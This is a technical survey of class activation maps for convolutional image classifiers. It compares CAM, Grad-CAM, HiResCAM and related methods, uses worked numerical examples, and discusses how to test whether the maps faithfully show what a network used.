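# Class activation maps as explanations, and training classifiers to rely on fewer image regions

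## How a class activation map is computed and what it shows

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for one class, such as "boat". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) for convolutional neural networks, then the standard networks for recognising images. Many variants have followed, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse one.

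People use these maps mostly to check whether a classifier reaches the right label for a good reason. For instance, a classifier might recognise boats by responding to the water in every picture, and a heatmap centred on the water would reveal this. Whether the map correctly shows what the network used is a separate question from whether the network used the right evidence, so even a good classifier can have an inaccurate map. Some researchers now train classifiers to rely on only a few regions of each image, which makes the maps smaller and easier to read. Whether this also makes the maps more accurate depends on how they are computed.

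### From feature maps to a class score

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The feature maps usually get smaller in later layers. A network that takes a 224 × 224 pixel photograph commonly ends with feature maps of 7 × 7 positions, and may have 2,048 of them. Each position in these last maps is called a cell.

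Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average over all cells, leaving one number per filter. A final linear layer then computes a score for each class by multiplying each average by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant called the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

To get a CAM, Zhou and colleagues apply the class's weights one step earlier, before any averaging. Write Aₖ(i) for the value of feature map k at cell i, and wₖ for the class's weight on that feature map. The class activation map is

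M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)

Pooling and weighting are both sums, so their order makes no difference. With N cells and bias b:

score = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) = b + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) = b + (1/N) Σᵢ M(i)

The class score is the average of the class activation map plus the bias. For example, suppose there are two feature maps with four cells each, [4, 0; 0, 0] and [1, 1; 1, 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the class has weights 2 and −1 and no bias. Pooling the feature maps first gives averages of 1 and 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Weighting and summing the feature maps first gives the class activation map [7, −1; −1, −1], whose average is also (7 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1. The top-left cell added 1.75 to the score, and each of the other three subtracted 0.25.

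This split is exact, and published versions differ only in how they write the pooling and handle the bias. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a plain sum and set the bias to zero, because it had little or no effect on accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which applies the same kind of map to detectors for concepts such as "horse", spreads the bias evenly over the cells so that the map adds up to the full score. Otherwise, a large bias can leave the map with the same sign everywhere, making it useless as a picture.

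The split is exact only if the network ends in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list the widely used ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families among the networks with this ending. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild older networks to end this way, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. For networks with other endings, the usual substitute is Grad-CAM, which derives the weights from averaged gradients and does not guarantee an exact split.

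The two steps can be done in either order without changing the scores. In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) build a network in which a layer computes the class maps first, and pooling then averages each map into a score. Each map, called an evidence map, is then part of how the network makes its prediction, so a training penalty can act on it directly.

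How wide a CAM spreads depends partly on the pooling used in training. Every supportive cell raises the score under average pooling, while only the strongest cell counts under max pooling, so Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to teach the network to respond to all the distinctive parts of an object. They trained GoogLeNet both ways and drew boxes around the highlighted regions. The two versions classified about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% for average pooling and 35.6% for max pooling, but average pooling localized objects modestly better. Its localization error was 43.0%, against 45.3% for max pooling, when any of the network's five top-ranked classes could supply the correct label and box, and 56.4% against 57.8% when only the top-ranked class could.

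### What the coloured overlay leaves out

Before displaying M, software normally sets the negative values to zero, divides by the largest value so that everything lies between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Kim, Choe and colleagues objected in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) that these adjustments are not part of the computation the network learned to perform.

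In the example, setting the negative values to zero turns [7, −1; −1, −1] into [7, 0; 0, 0], and rescaling turns that into [1, 0; 0, 0]. The average is now 0.25, so it no longer matches the score of 1. Quite different maps can also produce the same picture. The map [0.7, −0.1; −0.1, −0.1] becomes [1, 0; 0, 0] too, although its score is only 0.1. So does [7, −9; −9, −9], whose average is −5. Three quarters of that image counted heavily against the class, but the viewer sees one bright spot on a neutral background.

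Another common method subtracts the smallest value from every cell and divides by the range. This keeps some information about the negative cells but moves the zero point, so a cell that contributed nothing to the score appears faintly coloured whenever another cell is negative.

Stretching the map to the size of the image hides how coarse it is. For a 224 × 224 image, a 7 × 7 map has only 49 values, one for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. Interpolation turns these into an overlay of 50,176 pixels and creates the smooth contours that seem to follow an object.

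### A cell is not a patch of pixels

Even the block of pixels under a cell is misleading, because the cell also depends on pixels outside it. The part of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field, which grows with every layer. One layer of 3 × 3 filters gives a field three pixels wide. A second layer widens it to five, or to seven if the first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time.

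Receptive fields become much wider in deep networks. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16, a network from 2014, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. Their formulas also give the field's position. The top-left cell's field ends at pixel 121 in each direction for VGG-16, a little past the middle of a 224-pixel image, and at pixel 243 for ResNet-50, beyond the far edge. All 49 of ResNet-50's cells can therefore draw on every pixel of such an image, so a bright cell in the top-left corner could in principle get its value from something at the bottom right.

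In practice, pixels near the centre of the field influence the cell more than pixels at the edge, because they can reach it by many more routes through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. This partly justifies the usual reading of a CAM. However, the proof relies on assumptions such as random weights, and the researchers also found that the effective field widens during training.

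Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked at trained networks instead. They altered an image step by step to push a single cell's values towards zero, then marked the pixels that had changed most. On a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a compact part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In a 34-layer face-recognition network, cells depended on pixels in or near their own region, but in the 50- and 101-layer versions, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable for deep networks. Their example images show that cells can depend on pixels outside their own region, but not how often this happens. The CAM still divides the score correctly among cells, but a cell's share of the score may not come from the pixels at that cell's position.

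### Different maps, identical predictions

Another difficulty is that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same number d to every score multiplies each exponential by e^d, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same map to every class's map therefore raises every score by that map's average but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

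Suppose the class in the earlier example is "boat", and a rival class, "car", has weights 1 and −1. The table shows what happens when both classes' weights on one feature map shift by the same amount.

| Change to both classes' weights | Map for boat | Map for car | Scores | Probability of boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [7, −1; −1, −1] | [3, −1; −1, −1] | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| First weight lowered by 2 | [−1, −1; −1, −1] | [−5, −1; −1, −1] | −1 and −2 | 73% |
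| Second weight raised by 2 | [9, 1; 1, 1] | [5, 1; 1, 1] | 3 and 2 | 73% |

All three networks give the same probabilities for every image. But in the second row, the boat map no longer has a hot cell, and setting negative values to zero leaves the overlay blank. In the third row, cells that counted against "boat" now count for it. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one network over another. Each map still averages exactly to its class's score, but all the scores can shift by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

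*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, British Machine Vision Conference 2025) describes two forms of this problem. In additive logit shift, a shared change in the weights brightens or dims regions of the map. In sign collapse, it turns positive contributions negative. To fix this, Oh and Noh add a second output branch. They copy the structure of the final layers with fresh weights, freeze everything else, and train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. A sigmoid function turns each of the copy's scores into a probability without reference to the other classes, so a shift in the scores no longer cancels. The original branch still picks the label, but the map is computed using only the new branch's positive weights.

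The paper evaluates the maps by average drop, which measures how much confidence the model loses when the image is multiplied by its heatmap, darkening everything outside the highlight. Lower is better. With plain CAM on ResNet-50, the drop fell from 44.2% to 13.9% on a dataset of bird species and from 48.9% to 3.8% on one of car models. The paper describes the gains as free of exceptions, but its own table shows that the drop got worse in 3 of 20 comparisons, including plain CAM on VGG-16 with the car images, where it rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. Localization results were also mixed, with small losses for Grad-CAM on two of three networks.

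A more basic reservation is that the new map removes the ambiguity by explaining a different classifier. It describes the new branch, whose weights Oh and Noh fitted separately, while the label still comes from the old branch. The two branches share their feature maps, so they will often agree, but they don't have to.

Subtracting one class's map from another's avoids this. In all three rows of the table, boat minus car is [4, 0; 0, 0], because anything added to both maps cancels. The average of this difference map, 1, is the gap between the two scores, which determines the ratio of the two probabilities. However, the map explains only why the network scored boat above car, and a network with 1,000 classes has 999 such maps for each prediction.

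Kim and colleagues tested whether difference maps picked out the body parts that distinguish two bird species, using 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts. On a measure of precision, CAM scored 29.6 and simple input gradients scored 13.9. But they rescaled each map before subtracting, which disrupts the cancellation. Their own method, CALM, scored 34.3. It trains the network to output, for each cell, the joint probability that the image belongs to the class and that the decisive cue lies in that cell. These values add up to the predicted probability, which leaves no free shift. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, CALM reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%.

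### Ways to measure a map

A map is faithful if it correctly shows which regions the model used, whether or not it was sensible to use them. Faithfulness differs from agreement with annotation, which is how well the map overlaps the region that people marked as the object or lesion. In the standard example, from Draelos and Carin, a model recognises trains by the tracks, so a faithful map highlights the tracks and agrees poorly with an outline of the train.

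The usual measure of agreement between the highlight and the object is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If each covers four cells and they share two, the IoU is 2/6, or about 0.33. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the IoU depends on the cut-off used to define the highlight. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

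Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to test an explanation. An accurate map would score poorly if the model relied on background such as tracks, while a method that always highlighted the most object-like thing in the picture would score well. Annotators can't provide a better reference, because nobody can mark by hand the regions that a network used. Once other evidence has established that the map is faithful, IoU can be used to evaluate the model, and a low value can indicate that the model relies on the background.

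The most common test of faithfulness is the deletion test. As *CAMAL* (2026) describes it, pixels are ranked by the map and blanked out from the highest-ranked down, while the model's confidence is recorded. If the map ranks the pixels well, confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. Both tests need a control, because blanking out enough of any image will make the classifier fail. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) uses a random order as the control for deletion. Over 200 test images, the area under the deletion curve was 0.081 when Grad-CAM set the order and 0.211 when the order was random.

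That comparison is good evidence that the highlighted pixels mattered, but it doesn't prove that the map is correct in detail. The blanked-out image is also unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and Günther point out that black patches introduce sharp edges that may resemble features of some class, while blurring can leave enough detail for a modern network to use. Draelos and Carin argue that only a mathematical proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of model. That seems too strict for comparing methods on networks where no proof exists, but CAM does have such a proof, and most of its successors don't.

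Tests that keep only the highlighted region are harder to interpret when that region is small. In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced sharper maps, and the model lost 97.4% of its confidence on average when shown only the regions they highlighted. The study concludes that the sharper maps were less faithful because they left out context that the network used. That may well be right, but a smaller highlight also leaves fewer pixels in the image, so the model would lose some confidence however well the map ranked them.

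### Why a highlight can be broad or misplaced

If a heatmap for "boat" extends from the hull over the surrounding water, the model may be using the water to identify the boat. In that case the map is faithful and the problem is in what the network learned, so a better heatmap method would not fix it. A direct test is to replace the water while leaving the boat unchanged. If the "boat" score falls sharply, the model was using the water, though the edit itself may have caused some of the drop.

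The map may also misrepresent the model, which could be relying on the hull alone while the procedure that draws the map spreads colour beyond it. The raw CAM rules out this error at the level of cells for a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, apart from the shift that softmax leaves undetermined. The error remains possible for other networks, and for any map that has been cut and rescaled. Retraining the classifier would be the wrong response to it.

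Alternatively, the grid may be too coarse. A cell at the waterline covers both hull and water, its receptive field includes far more of each, and interpolation blurs the result further. Zhou and colleagues had this problem with GoogLeNet, whose last feature maps measured 7 × 7. They removed some late layers to obtain a 14 × 14 grid and added a new layer on top. Classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but five-guess localization error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, although they also added a layer and retrained the network. A finer grid does not by itself make receptive fields smaller. Djoumessi and colleagues addressed both the coarse grid and the large receptive fields by using a network in which each cell depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels, in images 512 pixels wide.

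## Grad-CAM and HiResCAM: what averaging the gradients does

Many networks don't end with the layers that a plain CAM requires. VGG-16, for example, passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so a feature map has no single weight for each class. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) estimates such a weight from gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it is still widely used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 studies of AI on tissue slides, lists it among the field's familiar heatmaps.

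### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM starts from a trained network, an image and a class. The network computes its last feature maps and the class score s, before softmax. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradient of s at every cell of every feature map. This is the rate at which the score would change if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the N cells of each feature map, which leaves one weight per feature map:

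αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps, as CAM does, and sets negative totals to zero:

G(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

The last operation, ReLU, keeps only the cells that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justified it partly by showing that it lowered localization error on ImageNet from 75.0% to 59.7%. Localization error measures how well the map agrees with annotations, so the improvement is not evidence that ReLU makes the map more faithful.

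Grad-CAM spread because it works on any convolutional network without retraining. Rebuilding VGG-16 for a plain CAM raised its error rate on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM located objects about as well without changing the network. It needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. The score s can be any output that has a gradient, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

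The researchers also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a VGG-16 model they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained it on 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement fits what the maps suggested, although balancing the training data might have helped even if the maps had looked different.

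### The evidence that Grad-CAM follows the model

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the class score changes. They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if both rank the regions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, the average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for a variant called Guided Grad-CAM.

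Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values at each ReLU. The product shows fine detail such as a cat's stripes. Guided backpropagation alone had a correlation of 0.168.

Both Grad-CAM correlations are higher than those of the alternatives in the comparison, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, since covering a patch creates an unnatural image. Plain CAM scored lower, at 0.208, probably more because it required a rebuilt network than because of any difference between the methods. Apart from the ReLU, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map on any network where CAM is possible.

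In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends at all on what the network has learned. In their parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heatmap changed. In their data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them with over 95% accuracy. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how images relate to labels.

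Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM variant with the higher correlation (0.261). For an X-ray of a hand, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture whether the network's weights were trained or random.

Grad-CAM's pass was less clear by the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images. Adebayo and colleagues used it to compare maps from Inception v3, an ImageNet network, before and after randomisation. Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

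Later work makes such scores harder to interpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise images never resemble each other. They also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image and those parts probably still contribute most to the output. They conclude that the parameter test can show whether a map responds to randomisation but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the test uses specially built images.

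Passing this test therefore shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's learned weights, but not that they depend on them in the right way. The weights Grad-CAM gives to feature maps are averages of gradients, which change when the network's weights change, so the method could pass even if averaging gave credit to the wrong cells.

### What the averaging removes

Draelos and Carin argue that averaging the gradients prevents Grad-CAM from changing one cell of a feature map relative to another. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by one number, which can only brighten, dim or invert its pattern. A network with a fully connected layer after its feature maps can change cells relative to each other, because that layer has a separate weight for every location.

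Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, [3, 3], and the final layer gives them the weights [2, 0]. The score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6, and all of it comes from the first cell. The gradient at each cell equals its weight, so the gradients are [2, 0] and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 1 and shows [3, 3], so half of the highlighting falls on the second cell, which had no effect on the score.

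Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i) = Σₖ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

In the example this gives [6, 0]. The table adds three more cases, all with one feature map and no bias.

| Feature map | Weights by location | Score | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 3] | [2, 0] | 6 | [6, 0] | [3, 3] |
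| [1, 3] | [2, 0] | 2 | [2, 0] | [1, 3] |
| [3, 3] | [4, −2] | 6 | [12, −6] | [3, 3] |
| [3, 1] | [2, −2] | 4 | [6, −2] | [0, 0] |

In the second row, Grad-CAM's brightest cell is the one that the network gave no weight. In the third, a cell that lowered the score appears as support for the class. Averaging can also hide evidence instead of spreading it. In the last row, the weights average to zero, so Grad-CAM is blank although the first cell added 6 to the score.

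The first row also shows that adding up a map is a poor way to check it. Both maps add up to the correct score of 6, but only HiResCAM puts the 6 in the right place.

### Where HiResCAM is exact

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any network whose last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer. Write wₖ(i) for the class's weight on feature map k at cell i. The score is then

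s = b + Σₖ Σᵢ wₖ(i) Aₖ(i)

The gradient of s with respect to Aₖ(i) is simply wₖ(i), because each value appears once, multiplied by its weight. Putting this into the definition of HiResCAM gives H(i) = Σₖ wₖ(i) Aₖ(i). These are the same products that the network adds up to get the score, grouped by cell, so

s = b + Σᵢ H(i)

Each cell's value is exactly the amount that cell added to or subtracted from the score. Grad-CAM replaces every wₖ(i) with the average for its feature map, so the cell values generally no longer sum to the score.

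Averaging the gradients doesn't change the map when the network ends in global average pooling followed by a linear layer. Every cell of feature map k then has the same gradient, wₖ/N, where N is the number of cells, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map before any ReLU. Both maps equal the CAM divided by N, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in average pooling followed by a single linear layer, so on their last feature maps it makes no difference whether someone uses CAM, Grad-CAM or HiResCAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes HiResCAM as more faithful and finer-grained than Grad-CAM, but that can only be true where the final layers treat cells of the feature map differently. Similar heatmaps are also weak evidence that Grad-CAM is accurate in general. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations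 Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found a striking resemblance between the two methods' heatmaps for two malware samples converted into images, but the heatmaps would have to match if the network ended in average pooling and a linear layer.

*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) extends the proof to AxialNet, a network for chest scans that scores each slice with one fully connected layer and averages the slice scores. Averaging only divides every weight by the number of slices, so the score is still a weighted sum of the feature map values and the proof still holds.

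It fails when there is a nonlinear function between the feature maps and the score. Suppose a cell has the value a, a hidden unit computes max(0, 5 − a), and the score is 5 minus the hidden unit's output. At a = 6, the hidden unit outputs 0 and the score is 5. A slight change in a doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore both give the cell a value of zero, even though setting a to 0 would lower the score to 0.

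A network with two or more fully connected layers normally has hidden units of this kind. VGG-16 is such a network, so neither method has a guarantee on the kind of network that Grad-CAM was meant to explain. HiResCAM also loses its guarantee when applied to an earlier layer. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network that ends in average pooling or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single fully connected layer. Even then, the proof covers only cells and raw scores. It doesn't remove the freedom that softmax leaves in the scores or show which pixels gave a cell its value.

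### The experiments on everyday photographs

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin needed networks on which the two methods differ, so they removed the average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and added a new convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, which has 20 classes such as "dog" and "sofa", and evaluated them on 1,449 images in which people had outlined the objects.

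One test measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each map and the locations the model used. For example, the distance between the maps [3, 3] and [6, 0] is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the modified ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class on both networks.

This test is circular as a comparison of the two methods, because the reference map of "locations the model used" is the HiResCAM map, so HiResCAM had to score 0. The proof justifies using that map as the reference, and the zeros add no further support. Grad-CAM's distances are informative, because they would have been tiny if the trained weights had hardly varied from cell to cell and averaging them had changed little. However, the paper gives no distance for a random or blank map, so it is hard to say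 how bad a distance of 0.63 is.

A test with an independent reference would be more convincing. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) provides one, with a network built so that it cannot use the bottom of the image.

Draelos and Carin also asked 42 workers to compare the maps. They showed the two heatmaps side by side for 250 randomly chosen pairs of an image and a class, without saying which was which. Workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, and they could answer that the two were alike. Five workers answered each question about each pair, giving 3,750 judgements.

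Grad-CAM's highlights were judged smoother or rounder more often than HiResCAM's in all 20 classes. They were also usually judged bigger and more focused on the object. The table shows the percentage of judgements that favoured each method in selected classes. In the remaining judgements, the two were considered alike.

| Class | Bigger: Grad-CAM | Bigger: HiResCAM | More focused: Grad-CAM | More focused: HiResCAM |
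|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71 | 14 | 53 | 26 |
| Sofa | 67 | 27 | 80 | 13 |
| Cow | 44 | 44 | 49 | 31 |
| Bus | 44 | 38 | 38 | 47 |
| Bottle | 40 | 54 | 54 | 23 |
| Bicycle | 31 | 42 | 40 | 38 |
| Potted plant | 22 | 68 | 40 | 45 |

HiResCAM's highlights were judged bigger for bottles, bicycles and potted plants, and more focused for buses and potted plants. In one potted-plant picture, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the scene, so a faithful map is not always compact. With an average of only 12 or 13 image pairs per class, the smaller reversals are unreliable, but the gap for potted plants is wide, at 68% against 22%.

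### Explaining a classifier and outlining an object

The third comparison used intersection over union (IoU). For each method, class and network, Draelos and Carin chose the cut-off that gave the best overlap with the outlined objects. Grad-CAM had the higher overall IoU on both networks, with 29.4% against HiResCAM's 28.9% on the modified DenseNet and 31.8% against 29.1% on the modified ResNet. But on the DenseNet, HiResCAM did better in 9 of the 20 classes, including birds, where it scored 31.4% against Grad-CAM's 25.4%.

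Someone who used IoU to measure faithfulness would conclude that Grad-CAM is more accurate than HiResCAM on networks where HiResCAM is provably exact. For example, if an object covers four cells and the network used only one of them, the correct map has an IoU of 1/4 with the object. A map that spreads the colour evenly over all four cells has an IoU of 1, although three quarters of its colour is on cells the network didn't use.

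The results for individual classes also show that IoU is a poor measure of this kind of error. On the modified ResNet, Grad-CAM's distance from the locations the model used was largest for aeroplanes (3.03), yet Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both had an IoU of 36.0%. The distance was smallest for sofas (0.63), where Grad-CAM's IoU was 36.3% and HiResCAM's was 28.3%. The crowd workers' judgements of focus have the same weakness, because the workers were in effect estimating the overlap by eye.

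IoU is the right measure for a different task, weakly supervised segmentation. Segmentation means marking every pixel that belongs to an object. Training a network to do this normally requires hand-drawn outlines, which are expensive. Weakly supervised methods instead use image-level labels such as "contains a dog". Researchers train a classifier on those labels and use its heatmaps as a first guess at the object's outline.

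Classifiers often need only a small, distinctive part of an object to recognize it. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network. In one picture of two people, the maps highlighted the faces and missed the clothes, and the resulting segmentation covered only the faces. They suggest that faces were the most distinctive part for the classifier. If so, the maps may have explained the classifier well even though they outlined the people poorly.

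Segmentation researchers therefore look for ways to widen the highlight until it covers the whole object. Grad-CAM's tendency to spread can help them, and Draelos and Carin suggest keeping it for that purpose. Their step-by-step example of one image suggests that averaging the gradients gives too much weight to certain feature maps, which in that image happened to cover more of the object. When the map is used as an explanation, this spreading is an error because it highlights regions that did not contribute to the score.

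The chest scan results show how much the comparison depends on the measure. Draelos and Carin measured the share of the highlighted volume that lay in organs where the abnormality can occur, which gives no credit for covering more of an organ. HiResCAM scored slightly higher, with 20.7% against 20.1% for Grad-CAM. For some lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin guess that these abnormalities look light grey and that the heart activates the same feature maps even more strongly. Grad-CAM would then highlight the heart even though the final layer gave the feature-map cells there little weight.

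HiResCAM also sometimes highlighted the wrong organ, but in those cases the model was at fault. For an overweight patient, the map for atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the large blood vessels. The map didn't show where the disease was, but it helped explain the prediction by suggesting that the network was using obesity as a shortcut.

Draelos and Carin then trained a second version with a penalty on HiResCAM values outside the permitted organs. The share inside those organs rose to 27.6% measured by HiResCAM, but only to 21.4% by Grad-CAM. The penalty acted directly on HiResCAM, so this comparison favours HiResCAM. As a separate check, the network's atherosclerosis score for the scan of a thinner patient with clearly visible calcium in the vessel rose from 108% to 157% above average.

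## A network that cannot see the bottom of the image: eight CAM methods tested

Nobody can normally be certain which parts of an image a trained network used, so it is hard to prove a heatmap wrong. To avoid this problem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a classifier whose output does not depend on the bottom of the image, so any highlighting there is a mistake. They tested Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and six other methods, which differ from Grad-CAM mainly in how they weight each feature map.

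### How the other six choose their weights

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted a map that would cover every object when an image contains several of the same class. They give an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, which respond to different patterns at 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's averages are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead. If gₖ(i) is the gradient of the score at cell i of feature map k, the weight is

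Σᵢ cₖ(i) · max(0, gₖ(i))

In the example, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 would make all three patterns equally bright. For real networks, the coefficients come from the second and third derivatives of the score at each cell, D₂ and D₃:

cₖ(i) = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σⱼ Aₖ(j))

The second derivative is zero in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues first apply an exponential function to the score.

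XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but counts each one in proportion to the cell's share of the feature map's total:

Σᵢ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i) / Σⱼ Aₖ(j)

In the earlier example, with a feature map of [1, 3], final-layer weights of [2, 0] and a score of 2, XGrad-CAM's weight is 2 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4 = 0.5, and its map is [0.5, 1.5]. This map adds up to the score, unlike Grad-CAM's [1, 3], but it still assigns three quarters of the total to the second cell, which had no effect on the score.

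Ablation-CAM does without gradients. It sets one feature map to zero, recomputes the score as sₖ, and uses the relative loss as the weight:

(s − sₖ) / s

Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights each feature map by using it to mask the image. It enlarges the map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. The map's weight depends on how the resulting class score compares with that of a baseline image, and a softmax over all the maps then makes every weight positive. Score-CAM is much slower than Grad-CAM because it runs the network separately for every feature map.

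Opti-CAM searches for the weights. It builds a heatmap from a trial set of weights, multiplies the image by that heatmap, and keeps adjusting the weights to raise the class score. The weights also go through a softmax, so they are all positive.

Eigen-CAM does not use the class. It lists each cell's values across all the feature maps, then finds the direction in which these lists vary most from cell to cell (the first principal component). This direction has one number per feature map, which serves as that map's weight, and the heatmap shows how far each cell lies along the direction. Eshghi and colleagues count it as an advantage that Eigen-CAM still works when the classification layers fail, but a drawback is that an image's heatmap for "dog" is the same as its heatmap for "cat".

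All six methods therefore apply a single weight to a whole feature map, as Grad-CAM does. HiResCAM is the only one of the eight that gives each cell its own weight. In the example with the feature map [1, 3], any positive weight leaves the useless second cell three times as bright as the first. With many feature maps, the colour on such a cell can still disappear, but only if positive and negative terms cancel or the feature maps active there get small weights.

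### Building a wall into the network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they kept the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

Blocking nine of the 14 rows hides only the bottom 24% of the image, because the receptive fields of the five open rows extend well below those rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the pixels and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows cannot affect the output.

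They trained two versions of the network on ImageNet, one with the mask and one without. The masked network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five highest-ranked) was 87.0%, against 90.4% without the mask. Its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, against 71.5%. The masked network is thus a reasonable classifier, probably because the objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be near the centre.

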